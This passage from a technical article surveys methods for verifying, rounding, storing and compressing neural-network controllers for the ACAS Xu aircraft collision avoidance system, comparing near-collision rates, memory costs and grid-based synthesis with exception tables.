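An earlier study, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, searched forwards on a simpler horizontal system with fixed speeds. It proved a separation of 1,046 feet, but the guarantee no longer held under slightly looser assumptions about the aircraft's motion. According to Bak and Tran, that analysis took 227 processor-hours. Their own method took 61 seconds for the same speeds, or at most about two processor-hours on their server. But the forward method covers the network without input rounding, and it can include pilot delay and sensor errors.

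### What coarse inputs cost

Rounding the inputs can make control worse because it discards information. The best evidence on how much worse comes from the original ACAS Xu table, which rounds each measured state to the nearest of its 120 million grid points. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared this table with networks that interpolate smoothly between the points. In 10 million simulated encounters, the table had 1.47 near collisions per 10,000 and the best set of networks had 1.45. Their first set had 1.85, so training made a much larger difference than rounding. Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations of this kind and did not simulate their own rounded networks, which disagree with the table at 1.5% to 3% of the grid points. Bak and Tran expect only a small loss but did not measure it for their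 grid.

A complete system may also do more than look up one grid point. To allow for uncertain measurements, ACAS Xu considers several possible states, weights their scores by probability and issues the advisory with the highest total. The scores come from a finite table but the weights do not, so the number of possible totals is enormous. The code also rounds again when it adds the weighted scores. A proof based on single grid points doesn't cover this step.

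The table of outputs is valid only if the deployed hardware reproduces the results exactly, which many processors and libraries do not guarantee. One solution is to measure the gap between the best and second-best scores at each grid point. If two machines both compute every score to within δ of its exact value, their results for any score differ by at most 2δ. A measured gap of more than 4δ therefore ensures that all such machines pick the same action. Without input rounding, states on a decision boundary would always fail this test. A finite grid can miss the boundaries entirely, and the designer can store fixed answers for the few points where the gap is too small.

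The aircraft could also carry the stored outputs instead of the network. Storing one of five possible advisories takes three bits, so the 120 million points need 45 megabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen estimate that older flight computers can hold up to 120 megabytes. But the weighting needs the scores as well as the advisories, and the scores take up more than 2 gigabytes.

### Starting from the grid

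The methods so far add a grid to a finished network. In *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023) start with the grid and train the network afterwards. They divide the plant's states into cells, calculate which cells each action can lead to, and derive a controller that is correct for unlimited time. They then train a network to reproduce the controller's table, and store every cell where the network gives an invalid action in a separate table of exceptions. On their test problems, this reduced the controller's memory by a factor of about 7,000 on average. The method still has to build the full table, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

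Christensen and colleagues use the same combination for the simplified aircraft systems. Their horizontal networks agree with the original table at 99.65% of the grid points, and the complete system, including exceptions, takes up 4.8 megabytes. The vertical system takes up 223 megabytes, almost all of it for exceptions. By construction, both systems give the table's advisory at every grid point if the onboard computer reproduces the network's outputs. This doesn't prove that aircraft stay apart, and Christensen and colleagues leave guarantees for the states between grid points to future work. They estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion grid points per network. Running a network on all of them would take only 20 minutes at a million per second, but the table of exceptions would be considerably larger.

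Two papers from 2026 avoid arithmetic altogether. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* replaces the networks with diagrams that reach an advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* uses trained controllers that consist mainly of small Boolean lookup tables and can be represented exactly as logic circuits. A logic circuit doesn't round, so the same inputs always give the same action. The paper's method, ReachECO, divides the plant's states into boxes small enough that the controller takes a single action in each, and analyses the closed loop box by box. It can then repair unsafe behaviour by changing part of the circuit.

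Bak's university, Stony Brook, is also developing the approach further in a project that runs until 2028. The project's page, *CAREER*, lists new data structures and repair methods among its aims. The number of state variables remains the main obstacle. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, praises such finite models for their strong guarantees but considers it unrealistic in most cases to expect them to represent a robot's surroundings faithfully.
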